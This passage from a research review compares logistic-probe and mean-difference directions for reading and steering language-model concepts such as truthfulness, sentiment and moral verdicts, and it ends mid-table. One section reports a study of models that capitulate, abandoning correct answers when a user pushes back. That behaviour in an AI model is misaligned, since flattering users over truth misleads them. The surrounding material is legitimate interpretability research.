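$$M = \log P(\text{true answer}) - \max_{\text{false}}\log P(\text{false answer}).$$

The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews, split in the same proportion. Each prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. Both measures resemble the verdict score.

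To equalise the disturbance, they measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the push leaves a prediction unchanged and grows as the distributions with and without the push move apart. Every direction's effect was read off at a small value of $K$, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, fixed for each model and concept.

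Detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on unseen examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at much larger values of $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

The gap was large for truthfulness. In LLaMA, a push along $m$ raised the margin by 0.33, making the true answer about 1.4 times as probable relative to its strongest alternative. The direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 21% of that effect, a factor of about 1.07. Its effect relative to $m$ was 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Many of these margin shifts would leave the model's preferred answer unchanged.

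For sentiment, the best probe had 0.99 to 1.11 times the steering effect of $m$. Directions between the two steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best of these on half of the test reviews, and on the other half its effect was 27% to 56% larger than that of $m$.

### What changed when the texts matched

The sentiment result depended on a mismatch between the texts used for reading and steering. The directions came from the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only its first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. In a control run, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompt, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives the effect of the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ as a multiple of the effect of $m$, and the best ranges of $\lambda$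 for each purpose with matched texts.

| Concept | Model | Effect at $\tau$, different texts | Effect at $\tau$, matched texts | Best for detection, matched | Best for steering, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $100\tau$ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ |
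| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | $32\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ | $32\tau$ to $316\tau$ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | $3\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $m$ |

With matched texts, the $\tau$ direction no longer rivals $m$ for sentiment in any model, nor is it still the best sentiment classifier. In LLaMA the best classifier is at $32\tau$, much of the way from $\tau$ to the mean difference, so the figure of 0.22 overstates how badly the best probe steers. The advantage of intermediate directions over $m$ disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks to 31% in Qwen.

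The result is reversed for truthfulness in Gemma. With matched texts, a near-optimal probe steers 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference $m$, mainly because the effect of $m$ fell from 0.56 to 0.19 once the instruction was removed. Even so, someone who tested only the two recipes in this setting would conclude that the probe is the better way to steer.

In all six rows of the table, the best steering directions lie closer to $m$ than the best detecting ones. This ordering is better supported than any claim about which end of the family performs best. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model with a coarser family of six directions. For steering and for detection, they found the range of $\lambda$ whose results fell within one standard error of the best, then compared the two ranges. The steering range was at least as close to $m$ as the detection range in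 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where $m$ itself did not raise the margin.

Rotating the hidden state toward a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, also gave the same ordering in the four cases where rotation reached the same disturbance. The best direction for steering was less consistent. Under rotation, an intermediate direction beat $m$ by 73% for truthfulness in LLaMA, but the rotation acted more strongly on task prompts than on the neutral sentences, and this favoured intermediate directions.

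Every direction in the family is computed from a formula rather than trained as a logistic probe. With only 2,944 TruthfulQA answers for LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, a lightly penalised logistic probe could find a direction outside the family. The results therefore support a claim about covariance correction, but a particular published probe might steer better or worse than the direction at $\tau$.

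### A concept defined by the model's own behaviour

The split is weaker for a third concept in the same study, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions, let it reply "I don't know", and labelled a question "unknown" if none of six answers was correct. They then steered toward "unknown" and counted how often the model abstained. They looked especially at uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts.

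At equal disturbance, the mean difference raised abstention on these errors by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction by 7, 9 and 1. A probe direction can therefore be nearly as good as $m$ at changing what the model writes.

The labels may explain the difference. The model already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" questions, so both directions largely separate questions it will decline from questions it will answer correctly. A probe trained on the model's own behavior may be closer to the computation that produces the answer than one trained on external labels of truth. Labels of moral content are also usually external, so truthfulness is the closer precedent for moral probes.

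Steering also transferred between models less well than detection did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' hidden states on neutral text and used them to transfer directions from one model to another. Probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. Mean-difference directions kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. The 12 comparisons also reuse the same three models, so they are far from independent.

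### Directions that classify alike and correct nothing

In some experiments, neither the probe direction nor the mean-difference direction helps. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions. Liu divided the errors into mistaken facts, broken reasoning and "overthinking", which means wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. For each kind of error, Liu computed a mean difference from correct responses and trained a logistic probe.

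The mean-difference directions for the three kinds of error were more similar to one another than the probe directions were, with an average cosine of 0.82 compared with 0.23 to 0.54 for the probes. These cosines compare kinds of error within one method, not a probe with its mean difference. Liu nevertheless reports almost the same accuracy for telling the three kinds apart, 51.2% for the probes and 51.5% for the mean differences, with chance at 33.3%. This similarity in accuracy is less certain because a caption in the same paper lists the 51.5% as the result for logistic regression.

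Liu then ran 29 steering configurations, most of them on 1,273 test questions. These included pushes along probe directions, along mean differences and along several directions at once, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the mean difference for each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Pushing along the part that all three mean differences share lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in full.

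A single configuration had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the size Liu considered important, so a single null result is weak evidence. The 29 null results together are stronger evidence, though they share a model and mostly the same questions. Liu also tested the code by using it to steer refusals. Pushing toward refusal produced more refusals than pushing away from it on seven of 50 borderline requests, and fewer on none.

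Liu's favoured explanation is that steering along the overthinking direction may also disturb the reasoning that produces correct answers, because about 88% of the direction coincides with the shared difference between incorrect and correct responses. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu notes that the same result would follow if correct reasoning depends on this direction.

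The experiment is a weak guide to moral verdicts for two further reasons. First, the probe is poor. It separates overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, and always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%. Second, the signal arises late. At the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, balanced accuracy is only 54.4%, against 50% for chance, so the probe mostly detects something that develops as the response goes wrong. Such a signal has much less room to develop in a one-word moral verdict, which in this respect is more like refusal than medical reasoning.

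A fixed vector may also be too rigid. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to compute a shift from each hidden state of an overthinking response, moving it toward the average for correct responses. This corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar failure of single directions in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They inserted an error into Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning and let the model continue, which it could do by ignoring the error, correcting it openly or following it to a wrong answer. A probe told the three outcomes apart with 75.0% accuracy, but in 11,556 steered responses, pushing along single probe directions did not switch one outcome to another at any tested layer or strength. A set of eight directions taken from a probe switched about a quarter of the error-following cases at the strongest setting,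 so at least part of the null result came from using only one dimension.

### When a better detection score predicts a better push

Other work seems to support the opposite conclusion from Sadeghi and Becker's, that directions which detect well also steer well. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. For each model, they took the mean difference between hidden states that preceded giving in and those that preceded holding firm, comparing only responses to the same question. They considered a direction usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded what shuffled labels would give.

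They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in answer switches (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

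Only removing the direction with the best score had a detectable effect, reducing switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts its causal relevance. The evidence for this is weak because it consists of one result from each of three models, which differ in size and training as well as AUROC. The interval for the smallest model also includes a drop of 4.8 percentage points, so its null result does not rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama excludes such a drop, but 13% of that model's responses broke down into repetition whether or not the direction was removed.

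Braun has broader evidence for a related pattern, from 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering with the mean difference was more reliable on datasets where that direction better separated positive from negative examples. It was also more reliable where the individual paired differences agreed more closely with their average.

The results mostly stop conflicting once comparisons between behaviours or models are separated from comparisons between methods of computing the direction. Braun, and Aamir and Bin Adil, use one method and vary the behaviour or the model. If the mean difference barely separates the classes, the model may have no consistent linear representation of that behaviour for steering to act on. Sadeghi and Becker hold the model and concept fixed and vary the method. Within one concept, correcting for covariance can improve the classification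 score by exploiting correlated noise while turning the direction away from the one that changes the model's answer.

A researcher could therefore use the separation along $m$ as a rough guide to whether a concept will steer at all, but could still be wrong to pick the recipe with the highest AUROC. The guide also has exceptions. In Sadeghi and Becker's main runs, $m$ moved the measured outcome all six times, although its AUROC was as low as 0.60, below the threshold of 0.70.

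### Controls for a fair comparison

Equal vector length is a poor basis for comparison. The hidden state at the chosen layer has a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker first scaled each push to the length of the state, but a push of one tenth of that length still disturbed Gemma about 100 times too much. Within a model, the discriminant end of the family could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as the mean difference $m$ for the same disturbance. Comparing them at equal length would therefore have lowered its share of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in LLaMA from 21% to roughly 15%, making the probe look less effective than it was.

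Their budget covers only the next word after neutral sentences, and two pushes with equal effects there may disturb the task itself by different amounts. The level of the budget matters less. When they re-examined their results at a quarter to four times the original level, the best steering direction still lay at $3\tau$ or beyond in every case. Wu and colleagues instead let each method use its own best strength and penalize it for lost relevance and fluency, which suits comparing practical tools but makes it harder to tell what the direction alone contributed.

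Steering along random directions shows how much of an effect any push would have produced. In the experiment on unknown facts, steering LLaMA toward "unknown" corrected 11% of one small group of wrong answers. Without a control, this could look like the model retrieving a fact it knew. A random direction that caused the same disturbance corrected 6% in LLaMA. In Gemma, the random direction corrected 9% and the mean difference 3%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that these wrong answers were nearly tied with the correct ones and that a small push in many directions could switch them.

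The two directions can be compared fairly only if both are taken from the same layer and applied there. In LLaMA, the best direction for detecting truth has an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. A push along $m$, with the budget set separately at each layer, raises the truth margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. If the probe came from layer 28 and the mean difference from layer 10, their effects would seem to differ greatly, mostly because of the layer. For sentiment, $m$ has a much larger effect in later layers than in early ones, so a layer chosen for one concept may be wrong for another.

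Token position and wording need the same care. When Sadeghi and Becker used directions fitted at the last token to score every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. Their matched run for truthfulness still has one mismatch, because the directions come from the end of the answer but steering starts at the end of the question. In a moral experiment, an analogous mismatch would be fitting a direction on the last word of a story and steering at the colon before the verdict.

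Anyone who tries many layers, strengths and directions will find one that does well by luck, so the choice and the final measurement need different data. Sadeghi and Becker required an intermediate direction to beat $m$ by at least 10% on a second set of questions, so a 9.6% gain for truthfulness in Qwen did not count. They also kept all answers to one question in the same split, because a direction could otherwise score better on a question that was also used to find it. Aamir and Bin Adil's search of hundreds of attention heads shows the effect of selection. The best head had a higher AUROC than the best hidden-state direction in seven of the eight models, but in three of those seven it did no better than expected by chance in a search that large.

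If a probe is overfitted or barely more accurate than always guessing the more common class, its failure to steer is weak evidence about probes in general. A fair report gives the held-out AUROC of both directions on the same examples, the strength of the probe's regularisation, and a check of the labels. Jia and Mu first obtained 99.9% accuracy with labels from a keyword rule, because those labels partly reflected how the inserted errors were worded. With better labels, the same probe's accuracy fell to 75.0%.

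Small steering effects can also come from numerical precision. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and changed nothing else, 10% to 12% of their outcome labels changed. Their largest steering effect was a drop of 4.8 points, so they ran the steered and unsteered conditions with the same precision and software.

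## Extraction methods compared on moral concepts

No published study appears to have steered the same moral verdict with both a logistic probe and a mean-difference direction. Some moral experiments compare the two methods on outcomes other than verdicts, and others test only one method on verdicts. The claim that a mean difference steers moral verdicts better than an accurate probe is therefore mostly inferred from results on truth, sentiment and other concepts.

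### A comparison on better and worse situations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran the closest comparison in *Representation Engineering*. They used pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. One scenario in each pair has higher utility, meaning roughly that it is better for the people in it. They extracted a utility direction from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B by several methods, including logistic regression, the mean difference and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which data vary most.

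Zou and colleagues tested each direction by using it to classify new scenarios, removing it to see how far accuracy fell, and steering the model with it. For the steering test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens for each, once steered toward high utility and once toward low utility. They then used a sentiment classifier to check whether the high-utility continuation was more positive.

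Zou and colleagues found that the logistic direction classified best, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The mean difference performed best across the three tests. PCA and a clustering method, neither of which uses labels, also had substantial effects in all three.

This is the same split as the one for truthfulness, this time on a moral dataset. But a continuation can be cheerful without approving of anyone's conduct, so a direction for pleasantness would pass the steering test. The test also measures only which of two continuations is more positive, not how much each push damaged the text. The result makes a similar split for moral verdicts more plausible, but it comes from one comparison in one model from 2023.

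### Kantian and utilitarian vectors from three recipes

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared extraction methods on moral reasoning. They built vectors for Kantian deontology, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, in which it depends on the welfare the act produces. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

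Xu and Sun gave each model published dilemmas twice, once with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons, and once with an instruction to apply one framework, whose definition was included. They recorded the hidden state at the last token after layer 20. They computed a direction in three ways: the mean of the differences between the paired hidden states, the first principal component of those differences, and the weight vector of a logistic classifier that separates the two sets of hidden states.

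A random vector is a weak control here. It can show that a push has an effect, but not that the effect is Kantian rather than a general increase in ethical language. Xu and Sun therefore compare each vector with the one for the competing framework. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it applies each framework. If $Y_K(v)$ and $Y_U(v)$ are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector $v$, the specificity of a pair of vectors is

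$$\tfrac12\big[\,Y_K(v_K)-Y_K(v_U)+Y_U(v_U)-Y_U(v_K)\,\big]$$

Specificity is zero if the two vectors have identical effects, however large. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful value in advance at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the evaluator's six-point rubric. They classified a result as below this margin only if its upper confidence bound was under 1/12, so a noisy estimate near zero would not be enough.

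| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between probe direction and mean difference | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cosine between Kantian and utilitarian mean vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Specificity of prompts that name the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Specificity of prompts that define the framework | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Largest upper bound on specificity, any recipe or positive strength | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
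| Identical answers under both mean vectors, stronger push | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separated the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks almost completely, and no extraction recipe came close to that separation. In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both frameworks. Instructing the model to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 for Kantian and 0.00 for utilitarian. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector left both scores at 0.83 and barely changed the wording.

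The three extraction methods gave almost the same vector, with cosines of 0.97 and above, so when one failed to steer the model's verdicts, the others did too. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a mean difference steers better than a probe that points in a different direction.

The choice of contrast mattered more than the recipe. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral request in two ways, since it asks for some ethical framework and also specifies which one. Xu and Sun split the vectors accordingly into a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$:

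$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d, \qquad \lVert d\rVert^2 = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

The last equation holds for unit vectors with cosine $c$. The specific part accounts for 5% of the squared length at $c=0.90$ and about 8% at $c=0.85$. The shared part closely matches the shift produced by a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework. A probe trained on this contrast can therefore be perfectly accurate by detecting that the instruction asks for an ethical framework, regardless of which one it names.

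Steering along the specific part alone helps only somewhat. At its natural length (the length of the average difference it comes from), this vector achieved about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random vector as long as the framework vectors. Longer versions reached between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's separation before the answers lost too much coherence or factual accuracy, while random vectors of similar length reached at most an eighth. The method can separate competing targets, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test in every model at twice their natural length. Those two vectors share much less of their direction than the framework vectors do.

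### Where the framework instruction acts

Xu and Sun also tested whether a better vector at the same place could have worked. At every layer, they replaced the final prompt token's hidden state with its state under the full framework instruction. This exactly reproduces the instructed model's next-token probabilities, but the answers that followed recovered at most a tenth of prompting's effect, probably because an instructed model keeps using the instruction's tokens as it generates an answer, and the patched run doesn't have those tokens.

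This suggests that a poor direction is not the main cause of the failure, but the argument does not apply to one-word verdicts. For those, the same patch recovers the answer by construction, so a direction at the final token could determine a "Yes" or "No" even though it cannot keep the model reasoning in Kantian terms for a paragraph.

The study's evidence about verdicts is also limited because its scores measure only the reasons in an answer. Those reasons can change while the decision stays the same. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend.

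The evidence for the null result is fairly strong within these limits. The main test used eight held-out situations, but Xu and Sun repeated it on 24 more with the mean vectors at the stronger setting. Over all 32, the upper bounds were 0.035 in Llama, 0.028 in OLMo and 0.012 in Qwen. The mean vectors also stayed below the margin with a second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, although its Kantian scores correlated with the first evaluator's at only 0.22 to 0.34.

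The side-by-side tests of the three recipes used only modest strengths, with maximums between a sixth and a half of the natural length. Later tests at higher strengths used mean vectors. A few of these reached the margin, including one at layer 26 in Llama with a specificity of 0.09, but none had more than about a sixth of the effect of prompting.

### Why the probe and the mean can coincide

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement between logistic and mean-difference directions for two morally relevant traits. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B answer the same users under contrasting system prompts, such as instructions to admit a past mistake or to deflect. For each trait, they trained a logistic classifier on hidden states averaged over the whole response. The cosines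 between the logistic direction and the mean difference were 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty.

A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, but 0.80 is 37 degrees, so the two honesty directions could steer differently. Herbster and colleagues steered with the logistic direction. Under system prompts that demanded dishonesty or dismissiveness, their steering methods raised Llama's honesty to about 62 to 77 out of 100 and its compassion to about 71 to 78, at settings that kept the text largely coherent. A logistic probe can evidently give a useful steering direction when it is close to the mean difference.

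Small samples may explain part of the agreement. Herbster and colleagues had 50 training scenarios per trait. Xu and Sun had 32 per source of dilemmas, split into two samples, so each classifier was trained on only about 16 pairs in a space of several thousand dimensions. With so few examples, the ways each one differs from its class average are nearly perpendicular to those of the others. Each example then has a similar influence on the boundary, so even with a very small penalty, the classifier's direction can lie close to the difference between the class means.

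A strong contrast combined with a penalty also keeps the probe close to the difference between the class means. The weights of a penalised probe are a sum of hidden states, each weighted by the probe's remaining error on it. Suppose the class averages are 6 logits apart on the probe's scale, and this gap is 20 times the standard deviation within each class. Scores within a class then typically vary by 0.3 logits, so the errors differ by about a third and the sum stays near the mean difference. If the gap were only two or three standard deviations, the errors would differ several-fold and the probe could point in a very different direction from the mean difference.

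Xu and Sun's data fit this account. The first principal component of their paired differences had a cosine above 0.999 with the mean difference, which happens when the average shift is much larger than the variation around it. Their contrast, a long instruction repeated before every dilemma, is far stronger than a changed verb in a story about a wallet.

A small sample alone does not guarantee that a probe will point along the mean difference. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six "moral foundations", categories from moral psychology such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one, in a 2,048-dimensional space. Reblitz-Richardson compared the foundations with one another, but did not directly compare each probe with its own mean difference. The average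 cosine between foundations was 0.41 for mean differences and 0.22 for probe weights. These figures would be the same if every probe had pointed along its mean difference.

If each probe departs from its own mean difference in a direction unrelated to the other foundations, the drop from 0.41 to 0.22 implies a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{0.22/0.41}=0.73$ between the probe and its mean difference, or an angle of about 43 degrees. Part of this gap may be sampling noise. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs and retrained the probes, the new probes had an average cosine with the original ones of only 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers, and somewhat more than 0.80 in most later layers.

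The probe and the mean difference therefore do not always give similar directions on moral data. They seem most likely to agree when the contrast is a repeated instruction, and less likely when the examples are varied sentences about conduct. No experiment has yet used such varied sentences, confirmed that the two directions clearly differ, and steered one-word verdicts with both. There are also too few comparisons so far to separate the effects of sample size, penalty and contrast, which would require varying them one at a time.

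### Logistic directions that move verdicts

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple rule that probes do not steer moral verdicts. Shi attached two kinds of question to short moral scenarios. Rule-framed questions followed the pattern "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?", while consequence-framed ones asked whether the action was acceptable given "the outcomes and effects on those involved". Half of the 720 training examples had "permissible" as the correct verdict and half "prohibited", in equal numbers for both kinds of question.

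Shi trained one logistic probe to tell the framings apart and another to tell permissible from prohibited examples. Shi fitted both with penalised regression on standardised hidden states, then converted the weights back to the original scale. The earlier analysis of penalties showed that this procedure can turn a probe's direction away from the mean difference. Shi compared the probe directions with random vectors and rewritten prompts, but not with mean differences.

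In Qwen2.5-7B, a push of strength 40 along the framing direction changed the verdict score, the log-odds of "acceptable" or "yes" against "unacceptable" or "no", by an average of 1.72 in absolute value. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than five. Two random vectors of the same length changed the score by 0.78 and 0.64, less than half as much, though two vectors give only a rough idea of what random pushes do.

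The direction from the verdict probe steered less well than the framing direction. The probe classified permissible and prohibited benchmark examples with 100% accuracy, whereas the model answered only 61% of them correctly. On permissible examples, pushing along the framing direction at strength 60 raised the verdict score by 2.24, but pushing toward "prohibited" along the verdict direction at the same strength lowered it by only 1.11. Random vectors would shift the score by about 1.0 to 1.2 at this strength if their effects grew in proportion to it. These figures are not fully comparable, because the random effects are averages of absolute shifts and the 1.11 is an average of signed shifts, but the verdict direction's effect was not clearly larger than a random vector's.

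This is the closest the moral literature comes to an accurate verdict probe that steers weakly, but it is far from a clean demonstration. The training set balances framings and verdicts overall but not within each source of scenarios, so a probe may partly be detecting the source. The framing probe's accuracy fell from 100% on the benchmark to 59% on newly written questions, while a simple keyword detector reached 75%. Without a mean difference for the same labels, we cannot tell whether another extraction method would have steered the verdict better.

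It is also unclear what the framing direction represents. A positive push made approval more likely in all four combinations of framing and correct verdict. Shi argues against a general bias toward approval using ten scenarios in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four to seven out of ten and changed no answers on the consequence-framed ones. But the verdict score on the consequence-framed questions also rose by 2.61, and Shi acknowledges that the model may have been too confident for its answers to flip, so a general push toward "acceptable" remains a plausible explanation.

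### Contrastive directions for permissive verdicts

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used a contrastive method instead of training a probe. They compared prompts such as "Lying to save face is morally" and "Lying to save lives is morally" in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 284 pairs, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activation from the other's and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed the original prompt. They used the outputs of MLP blocks at ten layers rather than full hidden states.

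At the best strength, 278 of the 284 prompts came out on the permissive side, compared with 253 before steering. Only 57 of the shifts, or 20.1%, went in the expected direction by more than 0.078 logits, the threshold Liga and Yu set from unrelated prompts. This threshold is low, since a shift of 0.078 logits changes the odds by 8%. At the other five strengths, the success rate was between 0.4% and 3.5%. Liga and Yu chose the best strength using the same pairs on which they report results.

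Liga and Yu's procedure also helps determine the sign of the effect. Before the main test, they applied a small push at each layer and reversed the vector if the score moved the wrong way. A random vector would often pass the test after this correction, and the study has no random-vector control. Their near-perfect results from steering only a few selected neurons have the same weakness, because they set the sign of each neuron's push with a similar trial.

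These vectors also differ from the mean-difference directions in earlier comparisons because each comes from one pair of prompts and is added to a prompt from that pair, which resembles partial activation patching. Each vector includes everything that distinguishes "save lives" from "save face", including the topic, so changing a verdict with it would not show that one direction represents permissibility across many acts.

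Averages over many examples give better evidence on that point. Liga and colleagues found that steering with the mean difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions of their phrases shifts judgments in all 14 models they tested. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar effect for vectors that capture how the model's hidden state changes when a scenario's context changes. Stronger steering shifted the model's judgments further for all three kinds of moral variation, including a consequentialist one. These results do not show that logistic probes trained on the same examples would do worse.

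### A changed probe reading is not a changed answer

Comparisons of extraction methods can also go wrong if the outcome they measure is the probe's own output. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, report both a result measured this way and a test on generated text. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through moral problems in four steps and trained probes to estimate the mix of five ethical frameworks at each step. They defined drift as how often the dominant framework changes from one step to the next.

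The researchers used the mean difference between reasoning with a stable framework and reasoning that drifts as their steering vector. In one analysis, they added 0.3 times this vector to stored hidden states at 14 layers per model and reapplied the probes. Estimated drift fell by up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. They did not rerun the language model, so its reasoning and final answers could not change.

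As in the wallet example, the push would change the probe's scores by the same amount even if it had no effect on any later layer. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the two percentages as upper bounds on what steering might achieve and do not base causal claims on them.

Steering during generation affected the two models differently. Before steering, answers that followed stable reasoning were more accurate than those that followed drifting reasoning, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama it left answers that followed stable reasoning 0.2 points less accurate than the others. The steering vector may not have caused these changes, because the steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones.

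## Moral information that is readable but little used in the verdict

Choosing between a probe direction and a mean-difference direction matters only if the verdict depends on the information, and some moral information hardly affects it. The simplest test is to change the text. If the model gives the same verdict on two versions of a story, there is no change in verdict for steering to reproduce by adding the difference between their activations.

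### One event told two ways

*Decoded but Unused*, a workshop submission, contains the clearest apparent case. Konrad and colleagues took 100 dilemmas from fiction, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut while others escape. He is a loyal man who does not hesitate in the sympathetic version, while in the condemning version the household uses a man who does not understand what is happening.

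Konrad and colleagues gave the same prompts to two versions of Gemma-3-4B. The pretrained model has only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned model was trained further to follow requests and answer questions. The verdict score compared "Yes" against "No", and the researchers calculated its shift by subtracting the condemning score from the sympathetic one.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
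|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a logistic probe for the framing, best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift in the verdict score (logits) | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version scores higher | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and answer directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The framing direction in the last row is the mean difference between the sympathetic and condemning versions. The answer direction is the model's output weight vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". For scale, two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

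The tuned model's median shift is 6.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 900. The pretrained model's average shift is near zero, and its narrow interval implies a standard deviation of only about 0.6 logits across dilemmas, so the average is unlikely to hide large shifts in opposite directions. Nine other tuned models from three families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, had average shifts of 3.6 to 17.8 logits.

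The probe's labels here mark how the story is told, not whether the act is acceptable. The two versions of a dilemma can differ in narrator and stated facts as well as tone. For example, the servant acts without hesitation in one version and could not have refused in the other. Sympathetic telling and acceptability diverged in 17 dilemmas, where the tuned model approved less of the sympathetic version. The wrongdoer tells the story in 15 of those. Simpler cues don't seem to explain the overall shift. The shift was 10.8 logits in ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, and replacing names with neutral labels in 40 dilemmas reduced their average shift from 9.0 to 6.2.

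### How the framing reaches the tuned model's answer

Konrad and colleagues then patched the final token's hidden state at layer 20 (of 34) in the tuned model, using the 83 dilemmas whose condemning and sympathetic versions differed in score by at least 2 logits. Copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run recovered 89% of the gap, and copying the other way recovered 52%. They attribute this asymmetry to the condemning state pushing the model toward its default answer. The model's average score was −12 for condemning versions, −8 for abstract ones and about zero for sympathetic ones.

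To find which part of the hidden state matters, they subtracted one version's hidden state from the other's for each dilemma and found the four directions that best capture how these differences vary. They then removed all four from the hidden state and measured how much of the verdict shift disappeared. The table compares this with removing the answer direction, the part of the four directions that remains after the answer direction is taken out, and four random directions (the largest effect among 20 random sets).

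| Layer | Answer direction | Four framing directions | Framing directions without the answer direction | Four random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
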